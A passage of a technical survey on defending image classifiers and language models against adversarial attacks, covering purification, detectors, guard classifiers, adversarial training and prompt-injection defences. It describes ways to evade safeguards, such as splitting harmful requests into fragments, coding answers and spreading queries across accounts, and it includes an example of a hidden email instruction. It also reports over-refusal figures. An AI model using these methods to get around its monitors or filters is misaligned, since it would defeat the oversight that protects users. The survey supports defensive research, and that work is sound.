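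A counterexample here is a point in the box, which may not be the embedding of any real sentence. A proof covers only the box, so an attacker could still find a wording whose embedding lies outside it. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) applies a similar analysis to guard classifiers built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B and trained to detect toxic text. Every box tested contained a point that the classifier got wrong. The paper calls these points safety holes, but a working attack would also need text whose embedding is one of them.

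SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks, applies smoothing to the text itself. It randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses. Its certificate assumes that a jailbreak always fails once at least k characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds, because success rates fall gradually as more characters change. It replaces the assumption with a probability estimated from known attacks. This is more realistic, but new attacks may behave differently, so the certificate loses its main benefit of covering attacks not yet seen.

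Randomly deleting parts of the prompt avoids that assumption. Suppose a guard classifier reads many copies of a prompt of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), each with all but 20 randomly chosen tokens deleted. An attacker who replaces one token affects only the copies that contain it, on average 20% of them. If the classifier judged more than 70% of the original copies harmful, it will still judge more than half harmful after the replacement. The table extends this calculation to more replacements.

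| Tokens replaced | Copies affected | Vote needed for a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | Over 70.0% |
| 2 | 36.2% | Over 86.2% |
| 3 | 49.2% | Over 99.2% |
| 4 | 59.7% | Impossible |

In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a more elaborate version that never deletes the fixed instructions around a prompt and trains the model to cope with missing text. They report that on Llama-3 it lowered the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2% and kept 94.1% of the model's usefulness on harmless requests, compared with 74.3% for methods that alter characters. The 1.2% was measured against existing attacks, and a better attack could raise it. The certificate covers only a limited number of changed tokens, and rewording a whole request will usually change far more.

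## Filters and detectors in front of the model

Many operators can't retrain the model they use, perhaps because they bought it or can reach it only through a provider's interface. They can still put a filter or detector in front of it that cleans inputs, rejects suspicious ones or detects repeated attempts to fool the model. A fair test of these defenses has to attack them and the model as one system.

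### Cleaning the input

The simplest cleaners remove detail that the classifier doesn't need. JPEG compression discards fine variation within small blocks of an image, blurring averages neighbouring pixels, and feature squeezing rounds colours to fewer levels.

Suppose a filter rounds the 256 brightness levels of a greyscale image to eight, such as 0, 36, 73 and 109. A pixel at 105 becomes 109, even if an attacker first lowers it by 8. A pixel at 95 also becomes 109, but lowering it by 8 first makes it round to 73, so the filter turns a change of 8 into one of 36. The filter removes nearly four in five of the changes made by an attacker who ignores it, but an attacker who knows about it can target pixels whose brightness is within 8 of a rounding boundary, which is true of 44% of brightness values.

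Rounding hides the gradient because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same. Attackers get round this with BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation). They run the filter normally to get the model's score, but calculate the gradient as if the filter had changed nothing. This works as long as the filter's output resembles its input. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that blurring and JPEG compression leave images close enough to the original for BPDA to work. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) lists compression and denoising among the simple defences already known to be ineffective.

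Purification is more ambitious. Like the newer smoothing methods in the previous section, it adds noise to the image and removes it with a diffusion model, but usually without the vote that makes a certificate possible. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) sets out the procedure of DiffPure, the version that most later work builds on. DiffPure mixes image and noise in fixed proportions:

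noisy image = √α · image + √(1 − α) · noise

where α lies between 0 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. With α = 0.9 and colour values scaled from −1 to 1, the added noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32. An attacker with the usual budget of 8/255 can change each value by only about 0.06 on that scale. The hope is that the noise drowns the attacker's pattern and that the diffusion model, having learned from ordinary images, produces an ordinary image again.

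*DiffAttack* (2023) found that more noise lowers clean accuracy, because the diffusion model reconstructs the picture less faithfully. Too little noise makes the gradient easier for an attacker to compute, so robust accuracy was highest at a moderate noise level.

Later work casts doubt on whether purification removes the attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports that purification rarely restores the original image and mostly smooths the perturbation into a weaker one. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tests purifiers against an attacker who knows the random numbers they will draw, and concludes that they resist attack mainly through that randomness.

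### How DiffBreak defeated purification

If randomness provides most of the protection, a test's result depends on how the tester handles the randomness. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) identified two errors in earlier tests.

Following the gradient back through every denoising step takes more memory than is practical, so testers either approximated it or computed it exactly by recalculating the steps as they went. Kassis and colleagues found faults in all the earlier implementations of the exact method. In some, rounding made the denoiser run at slightly different time points in the forward and backward calculations. Others averaged the gradient over too few random draws.

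Testers had also purified each finished adversarial image only once. A purifier draws new noise every time, so an image that fails on one attempt may succeed on the next. If one purification in ten gives the wrong answer, a single trial makes the defence look 90% reliable, but an attacker who submits the image ten times has a 65% chance of getting it through. Wang, Fu and colleagues had already warned about such resubmissions in *DiffHammer* (2024). An operator can respond by purifying several copies and taking the majority answer. With ten independently purified copies and the same error rate, a wrong majority would occur about once in 7,000 attempts.

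The table gives results for DiffPure and for GDMP, a version that keeps steering the cleaned image towards the input. Both were used to protect a large WideResNet on CIFAR-10. The two gradient attacks had a perturbation budget of 8/255 and were run against ten purified copies, while the low-frequency attack was run against 128.

| Attack | DiffPure, all copies right | DiffPure, majority right | GDMP, all copies right | GDMP, majority right |
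|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate gradient (BPDA) | 32.8% | 72.3% | 27.7% | 53.5% |
| Exact gradient | 17.2% | 39.5% | 7.0% | 16.8% |
| Low-frequency changes | – | 3.1% | – | 0.4% |

BPDA's approximate gradient made a DiffPure majority vote look almost twice as robust as it was. BPDA works less well against DiffPure than against JPEG compression because a diffusion model changes even clean images considerably.

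The last row uses a low-frequency attack that Kassis and colleagues adapted from a method for removing image watermarks. Ordinary attacks change each pixel separately, and the purifier's noise easily masks such patterns. This attack smooths its changes so that neighbouring pixels shift together. It replaces ε with a limit on a measure of how different two images look to people. On ImageNet, it reduced every combination of purifier and classifier to 0.4% accuracy or less. The tests used only 256 images per dataset, but a larger sample would hardly change the conclusion because the accuracies are so close to zero.

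Kassis and colleagues also tried this attack on an adversarially trained network, and its robust accuracy fell to 0.8%. The low-frequency result is therefore as much evidence against the usual pixel budgets as against purifiers. The exact-gradient row allows a better comparison of the two defences. An adversarially trained network of the same design kept 70.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, while DiffPure with a majority vote kept 39.5%. The tests weren't identical, but a gap of 31 points leaves little reason to choose purification over adversarial training if retraining is possible.

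Newer purifiers have better reported results. MimicDiffusion, for example, generates the whole image from noise and uses the input only as guidance. Its developers reported a robust accuracy of about 92%, but their software switched off a calculation needed for the gradient. With that corrected, Kassis and colleagues measured 26% to 28% under a majority vote. *TARO* (2026) confirms that standard purifiers score 0.0% against low-frequency changes and claims that its method remains substantially more robust. The MimicDiffusion correction is a good reason to wait for other researchers to attack the new method before accepting that claim.

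### Detectors of adversarial inputs

A detector only has to reject an altered input, which researchers long thought was easier than labeling it correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated all ten detectors they examined, which came from seven papers. Some were extra neural networks trained to tell altered images from ordinary ones. Others checked for unusual statistics in the image or inside the classifier, or tested whether blurring the image or switching off random parts of the classifier changed its answer.

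Several of these detectors did badly even when the attacker knew nothing about them. One, which used the outputs of the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of the images made with simple attacks. Against Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack, the best version they could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images. At that rate, the service in the first section, which gets a million inputs a day, would have about 280,000 false alarms a day. Another detector worked on handwritten digits only because the borders of those images are almost always black and attacks tended to brighten them slightly. On colour photographs, it found no difference between altered and ordinary images.

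Carlini and Wagner attacked a detector they knew about by treating "adversarial" as one more label. They combined the classifier and detector into one scoring function that ranks this label first whenever the detector would flag the image. They then ran their usual attack, targeting a wrong label other than "adversarial". One detector had caught 98% of attacks on images of digits when those attacks were not designed to evade it. The combined attack evaded it every time, and the average ℓ2 distance from the original images rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

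The detector that switched off random parts of the network was harder to defeat. It had caught 95% of ordinary attacks on colour photographs, and it still caught 60% of attacks that used the combined score. These attacks often failed because the detector worked with probabilities, which vary so much in size that the search couldn't balance fooling the classifier against evading the detector. Carlini and Wagner would have reported a fairly good defence if they had stopped there, but they wrote a different loss function and defeated this detector as well.

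### Why large claims for detection are doubtful

Tramèr's paper provides a way to check claims about detectors without attacking them. A detector withstands changes of up to ε to an image if it labels the original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every version altered by at most ε. Tramèr proved that anyone with such a detector could build a classifier that withstands changes of up to ε/2.

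Suppose a detector withstands changes of up to 8/255 to a photograph of a cat, and an attacker has altered the photograph by up to 4/255. The classifier gives the altered image to the detector. If the detector accepts it, the label is right. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches all images within 4/255 of the altered one for one that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label. The search always succeeds, because the original photograph is within range. Any image it finds is at most 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255 from the original, and within that distance the detector never accepts a wrong label, so the classifier answers "cat".

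The search this classifier requires would take far too long on a real network. But it needs no training data beyond the detector's, and Tramèr argues that a shortage of data limits robust classifiers more than a shortage of computation does. A surprising claim about detection at one distance therefore deserves the same scepticism as a claim about classification at half that distance.

Miller and colleagues' results for a 2019 detector implied that it withstood ℓ2 changes of up to 2.9 on 75% of CIFAR-10 images. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at half that distance, 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors, and the results for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. None of the papers had claimed such a breakthrough. Most had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks not designed to evade them.

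The check also works with current records. A claim that a detector withstands changes of 16/255 on 90% of CIFAR-10 images would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255. The RobustBench record at 8/255 is 75.3%, and Bartoldson's group estimated human performance at about 90%.

Tramèr also proves the converse of the theorem, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε, although that detector is equally slow and rejects some ordinary images. Detection may therefore still be useful, because allowing a defence to reject inputs may double the size of the perturbations it can withstand. Certified results are consistent with this, as one certified classifier reached 39% at 4/255 and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

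The proof has two practical limits. It needs a distance measure under which two small changes together are never larger than the sum of their sizes, and the usual measure for stickers and other patches doesn't meet this requirement. It also counts every rejection of an altered image as a success for the defense, so it ignores attackers who alter harmless inputs to get them rejected.

### Watching for the search

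Most attackers without the model's weights have to try many inputs, so a defender can look for the pattern of attempts. In the earlier example, estimating one gradient for a small colour image took 3,073 nearly identical queries. A monitor can store a short fingerprint of each recent input and raise an alarm when an account submits too many near-copies. This works without recognising any single image as adversarial, but the monitor has to allow for people who upload bursts of similar photographs or several edits of the same one.

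The operator of a language model can count how often a filter blocks each account. Suppose the filter wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless requests and these errors fall at random. Someone who makes 1,000 harmless requests then has about a 1 in 5,800 chance of being blocked five or more times, whereas someone developing a jailbreak may be blocked dozens of times. But real false alarms don't fall at random, because a user whose harmless question triggers the filter, such as a chemistry teacher, will probably ask similar ones. It is therefore better to have a person review an account with repeated blocks than to ban it automatically.

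Attackers can evade query monitoring by spreading their queries over many accounts, leaving long gaps between them, or developing the attack on a substitute model and submitting only the finished input. Monitoring also requires the service to keep a record of each user's attempts. Kassis and colleagues point out that a login system can block someone after about ten failures, while filters for spam or phishing often keep no such record. No one can monitor queries to a model the attacker has downloaded.

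### Guard classifiers for language models

The same choices arise for language models, where the filter is usually another language model. *Constitutional Classifiers*, by Anthropic researchers (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), describes guard classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The training data starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to permit, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and what to block, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for every category. Programs then translate, paraphrase or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and another model invents new attacks. The researchers add harmless material from contractors to reduce false alarms.

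One classifier checks the user's request. The other checks the answer as the model writes it, and after each token it estimates how likely the whole answer is to be harmful. If that estimate passes a threshold, the model's output is stopped.

Anthropic first invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all questions in a field. About 183 of them actively took part, spending an estimated 4,700 hours in total. Nobody got the prototype to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave. One apparent success came from a bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer. The prototype was unusable, however, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

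The researchers then built a version with smaller classifiers, more examples of permitted content and new thresholds. Computer-generated jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and less than 5% of the time with them. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, but that is only about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, so the figure isn't precise. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the computation. The 4,700 hours of human attacks were on the prototype, so they are weak evidence of how well this more practical version would do.

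#### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two ways around the earlier design. Attackers could scatter fragments of a harmful request through innocent-looking material, which got it past the input classifier. They could also have the model answer in coded language that looked harmless to a classifier that saw only the answer. Such disguises make the model less capable. On a test of difficult science questions, one lowered Claude Opus 4's score from 74% to 32%, and another lowered it to 49%. The difference suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's performance less.

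The remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It was more robust but needed 50% more computation. The researchers therefore put a classifier that needs less computation in front of it, to screen every exchange and pass on only the suspicious ones. They later replaced this first stage with a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the language model already computes internally. The researchers estimated, for another model family, that such a probe needs about one twenty-thousandth of the computation of even a small separate classifier. An operator who rents a model through an interface can't add a probe, because the probe needs access to the model's internal values.

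In the table, a serious jailbreak is one that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Compute (last generation = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
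| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The newest version's clearest gain is that it needs less computation. If the previous generation added roughly the 23.7% overhead that Sharma and colleagues measured, the newest version adds less than 1%.

Refusals fell less than the paper's summary suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own measurement for the previous generation is 0.073%. The newest version also refuses more than the two in the middle rows of the table.

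There is only weak evidence that the newest version is more robust than the last generation. At the last generation's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The systems also protected different models, and the rewards and questions changed between tests.

### Combining two filters

Both generations use more than one filter, and the result depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose filters A and B each catch 95% of harmful inputs, but A wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones and B only 2%. If their errors are independent, multiplying the probabilities gives the combined rates. The last column applies these rates to the service with a million inputs a day, of which 100 are harmful.

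| Rule | Harmful inputs missed | Harmless inputs flagged | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A alone | 5% | 5% | 50,000 |
| Filter B alone | 5% | 2% | 20,000 |
| Block only if both flag | 9.75% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Block if either flags | 0.25% | 6.9% | 69,000 |

Blocking an input only when both filters flag it lowers detection to about 90% but removes 95% of filter B's false alarms. Blocking when either filter flags it catches nearly all attacks but causes more false alarms than either filter alone.

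As with ensembles, combining filters helps less when their errors coincide. If an attacker's disguise gets the same 40% of harmful inputs past both filters, a system that blocks an input when either filter flags it misses that 40% and still has the extra false alarms. If filter B flags 20% of the harmless inputs that filter A flags, instead of 2%, a system that blocks only when both filters flag an input has 10,000 false alarms a day instead of 1,000.

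Filters that check different text are less likely to fail on the same prompt. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the prompts from their human test, and the safety-trained model gave harmful answers to about 14% of them. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%. Adding the output classifier as well stopped three quarters of the remaining harmful answers, leaving 0.5%.

Cunningham and colleagues measured the overlap more directly and found that, on recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped clearly more attacks, while combining the two classifiers helped only modestly. All three were trained on much the same examples, so the probe's advantage probably comes from reading the model's internal values.

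The newest system takes a weighted average of the probe's and classifier's scores instead of a simple vote. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic on to the classifier, and the final score for those exchanges is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. For example, if the threshold is zero, the probe gives an exchange 2 and the classifier gives it −1, the total is 0.65. The system blocks the exchange because the probe's high score outweighs the classifier's slightly negative one. But a harmful exchange that the probe scores too low never reaches the classifier, so the probe has to be very sensitive. It can be, because its false alarms only add some computation.

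### Tests by outsiders

Anthropic organised all the tests above, and outside experts have had more success against its classifiers than the paid volunteers did. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, British and American government testers found universal jailbreaks for versions of Constitutional Classifiers that protected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and Anthropic changed the design in response. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the reward programme, using automated tools and a lot of effort, also found universal jailbreaks for the system with two classifiers in sequence.

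OpenAI also screens in two stages. A fast classifier picks out conversations on sensitive topics such as biology, and a second classifier, which uses more compute, examines them. OpenAI says it gave the British testers unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and models with some protections removed, and let them switch off individual defences. This access brings the test closer to a white-box attack and shows which layer stops a given attack.

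*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were much cheaper to break, and costs differed more than a hundredfold across the four models. The estimates cover all of each model's safeguards, including its training, so they don't isolate the effect of the filters.

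The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports a similar spread in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Two models released six months apart differed 40-fold in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them, but the institute found weaknesses in every system it tested. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once an attack is automated, the hours that human experts needed are a poor guide to how much effort the next attacker will need.

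## Language models built and trained to resist adversarial text

Filters don't change the language model itself, so a prompt that gets past them can fool the model as easily as it could without them. Developers can also harden the model, but they can't simply copy the methods that work on image classifiers.

One obstacle is that text is discrete, so an attack can't change it by tiny amounts as it can with pixels. An attacker who may add 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 10⁹⁰ possible combinations. Greedy coordinate gradient, the gradient-guided search from the section on misses, avoids trying them all but is still slow. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) estimates that each attack takes hundreds of thousands of model evaluations.

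A language model's answers are also open-ended. An attack on a classifier only has to make the correct label less likely, because the classifier picks from a short list of labels. A chatbot can refuse or comply in countless wordings, and there is no formula for distinguishing the two. Researchers therefore write a harmful answer in advance for each training request and design the attack to make that answer more likely.

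Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection partly because they receive the developer's instructions, the user's request and any web page they read as one stream of tokens, with nothing in a token to show who wrote it. Image classifiers don't have this problem. Developers can train a language model to infer who wrote each part from context, or change its architecture to supply that information directly.

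### Training on adversarial prompts

The closest equivalent of Madry's method for text is R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues published in 2024. In the inner step, greedy coordinate gradient looks for a string of tokens that, added to a harmful request, makes the prewritten harmful answer more likely. In the outer step, training changes the weights to lower

−log P(refusal | attacked request) + log P(harmful answer | attacked request) − log P(good answer | ordinary request)

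The first term rewards the model for refusing despite the attack, and the second penalises it for giving the harmful answer any probability. The last term rewards useful answers to ordinary requests. Mazeika and colleagues found they needed it because the model could otherwise learn to refuse everything.

Even with shortcuts, such as keeping the same attack for several updates, R2D2 needs 2,570 passes through the model for each adversarial prompt. Xhonneux and colleagues timed one weight update at 26 minutes on a single data-centre processor.

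R2D2 also caused false alarms. The hardened model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and the same polite rewording got it to answer harmful requests. The harmful requests in the training data were mostly commands, so the model had apparently learned to refuse requests phrased as commands. Standard ability tests missed this because they usually leave out the chat template, the markers that show where a user's message begins and ends. The model refused far more often with the template in place, as it is in any real conversation.

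### Perturbing embeddings and activations

Before a language model does anything else, it converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. Numbers can change by small amounts, so projected gradient descent works on embeddings much as it does on pixels. Xhonneux and colleagues based their continuous adversarial training on this. The inner step adds a change δ to the embeddings of a harmful request and repeats

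δ ← δ + α · sign(∇ log P(harmful answer | embeddings + δ))

ten times, keeping the change to each token within a small limit, usually 5% to 10% of the average length of an embedding. The outer step then updates the weights with the same three-part loss as R2D2. The altered embeddings don't correspond to any real words, so no user could type the attack.

The method takes 20 passes per adversarial example instead of 2,570, and one weight update takes 3.2 seconds. Over a whole training run, it needed at least 299 times less computation than R2D2.

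A model trained against attacks that nobody can type might still be vulnerable to attacks that people can type. Xhonneux and colleagues tested this on five models with 2 to 7 billion weights. One attack, PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewording a request, succeeded 40% of the time against a model trained with R2D2 and 10% of the time against the same kind of model with continuous training. Robustness didn't improve when the researchers ran one version of the training without the attacks, so the gains came from the perturbations and not from extra practice at refusing.

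PAIR still easily fooled two of the models, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B, after the basic version of the training. Phi-3-mini withstood every attack after a different version, which compares each answer's probability with the original model's, but the test had only 40 harmful requests, and an attack with a true success rate of up to about 7% could fail on all 40. Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between resistance to embedding attacks and resistance to greedy coordinate gradient, but their p-value of 0.0075 implies that they calculated it from only four models. Their models refused fewer harmless requests than R2D2's but also tended, to some extent, to refuse commands and answer polite questions.

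Latent adversarial training applies the perturbation deeper inside the network, to internal values called activations. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, expected this to work better because deeper layers represent features more abstract than individual words. The inner step changes the activations at four layers, only at the positions that hold the user's request, until a prewritten harmful answer becomes likely. Each layer has its own limit on the change. The outer step trains the model to refuse while those changes are in place.

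The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta. The last column combines attacks on embeddings with attacks on activations.

| | Original | Refusal training only | Refusal training under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test (MMLU) | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| PAIR succeeds | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
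| Greedy coordinate gradient succeeds | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |

Refusal training alone made the model more vulnerable to PAIR. Training under attack reversed this but lowered the model's general knowledge score by about 2.5 points. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't train a Llama-3 model on embedding attacks alone, so the table doesn't show how much the deeper perturbations contributed. The attack success rates may be too high. The researchers checked some of the automatic grader's results by hand and estimate that, in some cases, most of the attacks it counted as successful had failed. They could still jailbreak the hardened model manually, though with some difficulty.

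The training took nine times as many passes as ordinary refusal training, while R2D2 took 6,558 times as many. The difference in processor hours was much smaller, with R2D2 using about 36 times as many as this training.

*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, which adds some attacks made of real tokens to try to cover what training on embeddings alone may miss, and takes about as long to run. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation of why training on embeddings helps against typed attacks, but for a much simplified model.

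### Representation rerouting

Adversarial training has to find an attack before it can train against it. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this search with a method they call representation rerouting. They reasoned that a model writing a harmful answer passes through similar internal states whichever attack caused it, so training could disrupt those states instead of blocking each attack separately. They compare the method to a circuit breaker because it is meant to interrupt a harmful answer while the model is writing it.

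The program keeps a frozen copy of the original model and compares its activations with those of the model in training. The loss is

c₁ · max(0, cos(u, u′)) + c₂ · ‖v − v′‖₂

where u and u′ are the original and new activations on harmful text, and v and v′ are the original and new activations on text that the model should handle as before. The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the original activations are (3, 4), the new ones start out the same, with a cosine of 1. Once training has turned them to (4, −3), the cosine is 0 and the first term has nothing left to gain. The second term penalises any change on the other text. During training, c₁ falls by half from its starting value while c₂ rises from zero to meet it, so the program concentrates first on disrupting harmful answers and later also on preserving ordinary ones.

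A model that already refuses harmful requests rarely enters the states the method is meant to disrupt. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the requests from much of the harmful training text and kept only the answers.

| | Mistral-7B | Rerouted | Llama-3-8B | Rerouted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation quality (MT-Bench, out of 10) | 7.60 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| Harmful answers, average of ten tests | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
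| Harmless requests refused (WildChat) | 2.0% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 6.2% |

The paper's summary describes the method as preventing harmful outputs "without sacrificing utility", which fits the first row better than the last. Refusals of harmless requests nearly tripled on Llama-3. With that increase, a service that receives a million harmless requests a day would wrongly refuse about 40,000 more of them. The training preserved the model's activations on text that included XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound harmful, so a good XSTest score afterwards would be weak evidence that the model rarely refuses other harmless requests.

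Rerouting did protect against attacks that were not used in training. PAIR succeeded against the rerouted Mistral model 23.3% of the time, compared with 59.9% for a Mistral model trained with R2D2. The R2D2 model did better only against greedy coordinate gradient, the attack used in its training, and on requests translated into other languages. But a rerouted model trained on one category of harmful text did worse on less similar categories.

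In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) used a stronger search over embeddings, which requires the model's weights, and got harmful answers from both rerouted models every time.

Zou and colleagues also tested a probe that reads the activations and stops the answer when it detects harmful content. On Mistral, attacks succeeded 14.3% of the time on average with the probe and 11.2% with rerouting, at about the same rate of false alarms. The attackers weren't trying to fool the probe, so it might do worse in practice. Still, an operator could install a probe without retraining the model.

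### What a larger model buys

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (FAR.AI, 2024) reports attacks on language models of many sizes, using classification tasks such as spotting spam. Without safety training, larger models weren't consistently harder to fool. With adversarial training, larger models learned more from each adversarial example, but they gained less robustness for the same amount of computation because each pass through a larger model takes more of it.

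The researchers also worked out how much more computation an attacker needs to maintain the same success rate when the defender uses more computation for adversarial training. They plotted both amounts on logarithmic scales, where a slope of 1 would mean that a tenfold increase by the defender forces a tenfold increase by the attacker. On the spam task, the slope was below 1 at every model size. With a slope of 0.5, for example, a defender who uses 100 times as much computation forces the attacker to use only 10 times as much.

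The curves moved in the defender's favour as the models grew, and the researchers think larger adversarially trained models might eventually give defenders the advantage. That depends on the trend continuing well beyond the sizes they tested. The tasks also had fixed labels, which makes them easier to defend than open-ended conversation.

OpenAI has since put much more computation into searching for attacks in real text. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a language model that learned through self-play to attack other models. OpenAI uses the model's attacks for adversarial training, including training against prompt injection. Such an attacker needs a lot of training, but it can then write new attacks without a separate gradient search for each one.

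### Marking instructions and data

A developer who asks a model to summarise product reviews wants it to treat the reviews only as data. If a review contains an order to recommend a rival product, the model should summarise or ignore the order. *StruQ* (2024) uses ordinary software, called the front end, to put the developer's instruction and the untrusted text into separate marked fields and to remove anything in the untrusted text that imitates the markers. It also trains the model on examples in which the data field contains stray instructions and the correct answer ignores them.

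In tests, StruQ withstood a wide range of human-written injections, including some designed with knowledge of the defence, and had little effect on the model's ability. It improved security against injections optimised by a program but didn't stop them all.

SecAlign, a later method from some of the same researchers, keeps the marked fields but changes the training. Each example has an injected instruction and two answers, one that follows the developer's instruction and one that follows the injection. Training makes the right answer more likely and the wrong one less likely, whereas StruQ trains only on the right answer.

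Both methods rely on the model learning what the markers mean, and a token still has the same embedding in either field. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the embedding of every data token by 90°. In two dimensions, this turns (3, 4) into (−4, 3), which has the same length but points in a different direction. The same word therefore has different embeddings as an instruction and as data, so the network can distinguish them from the first layer on. The rotation adds no weights to the network.

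In tests on several versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral, ASIDE separated instructions from data much better than ordinary embeddings did and performed equally well on normal tasks. It also lowered the success rate of prompt injections, although the training included no attacks. The tests covered only single exchanges, where it is clear which text is data. In a longer conversation, a user may paste in a document and later ask the model to carry out the steps it describes. A model that never follows instructions found in data would fail to help.

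### Fixing the program before reading the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, doesn't rely on the model to resist injections. It uses the user's request alone to decide what steps to take, before any model reads untrusted text. Suppose a user writes, "Send Dana the report she asks for in her latest email." A planning model that never sees the email turns this into a short program:

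1. email = the latest email from Dana
2. title = the name of the report that the email asks for
3. file = the document with that title
4. send the file to Dana's address in the contact list

Ordinary software, called an interpreter, then runs the program. Line 1 fetches the email, in which an attacker has hidden an order to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. For line 2, a second model with no access to tools reads the email and can only return a title. The hidden order has no effect because the program contains no step that forwards the inbox. The attacker can't redirect the report either, since the address comes from the contact list.

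The attacker can still influence the title. Suppose the hidden text makes the second model return the name of a confidential salary list. The interpreter records where each value came from, so it can apply a rule before it runs line 4. Under this rule, a file chosen by text in an email may go only to people who already have permission to read it. If Dana has no access to the salary list, the interpreter stops and asks the user, but if she does have access, it sends her the wrong file.

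*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts these checks with an ordinary sandbox, which allows or forbids whole functions. If a sandbox lets a program send email at all, an injected instruction can use email to send out secrets. The paper also points to a weakness in the restricted form of Python that CaMeL's programs use. Because values can change type and errors can redirect a program, it is hard to prove where information can flow. The paper recommends a smaller language with limited loops and simple conditions.

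| Method | Guarantee | Cost | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ and SecAlign | None, only measured resistance | Retraining, and software that marks each field | Optimised injections |
| ASIDE | None, only measured resistance | Retraining with changed embeddings | Conversations with several turns |
| CaMeL | Untrusted text can't add steps, if the interpreter works correctly | Rules for each tool, a second model, and questions to the user | Wrong values within permitted steps, and false content in summaries |

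CaMeL offers the strongest guarantee of these methods, and an operator can use it with a rented model because it doesn't change the model. It suits tasks whose steps are clear from the request. If the user had written, "Do whatever Dana's email asks," no one could have written a useful program before a model had read the email. Strict rules also cause false alarms by asking users about harmless actions, and users who see too many of these questions will start approving the actions without reading. The methods can work together, as *ASIDE* suggests, with CaMeL limiting the damage from any injection that the hardened model still obeys.

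### Developers' measurements in 2026

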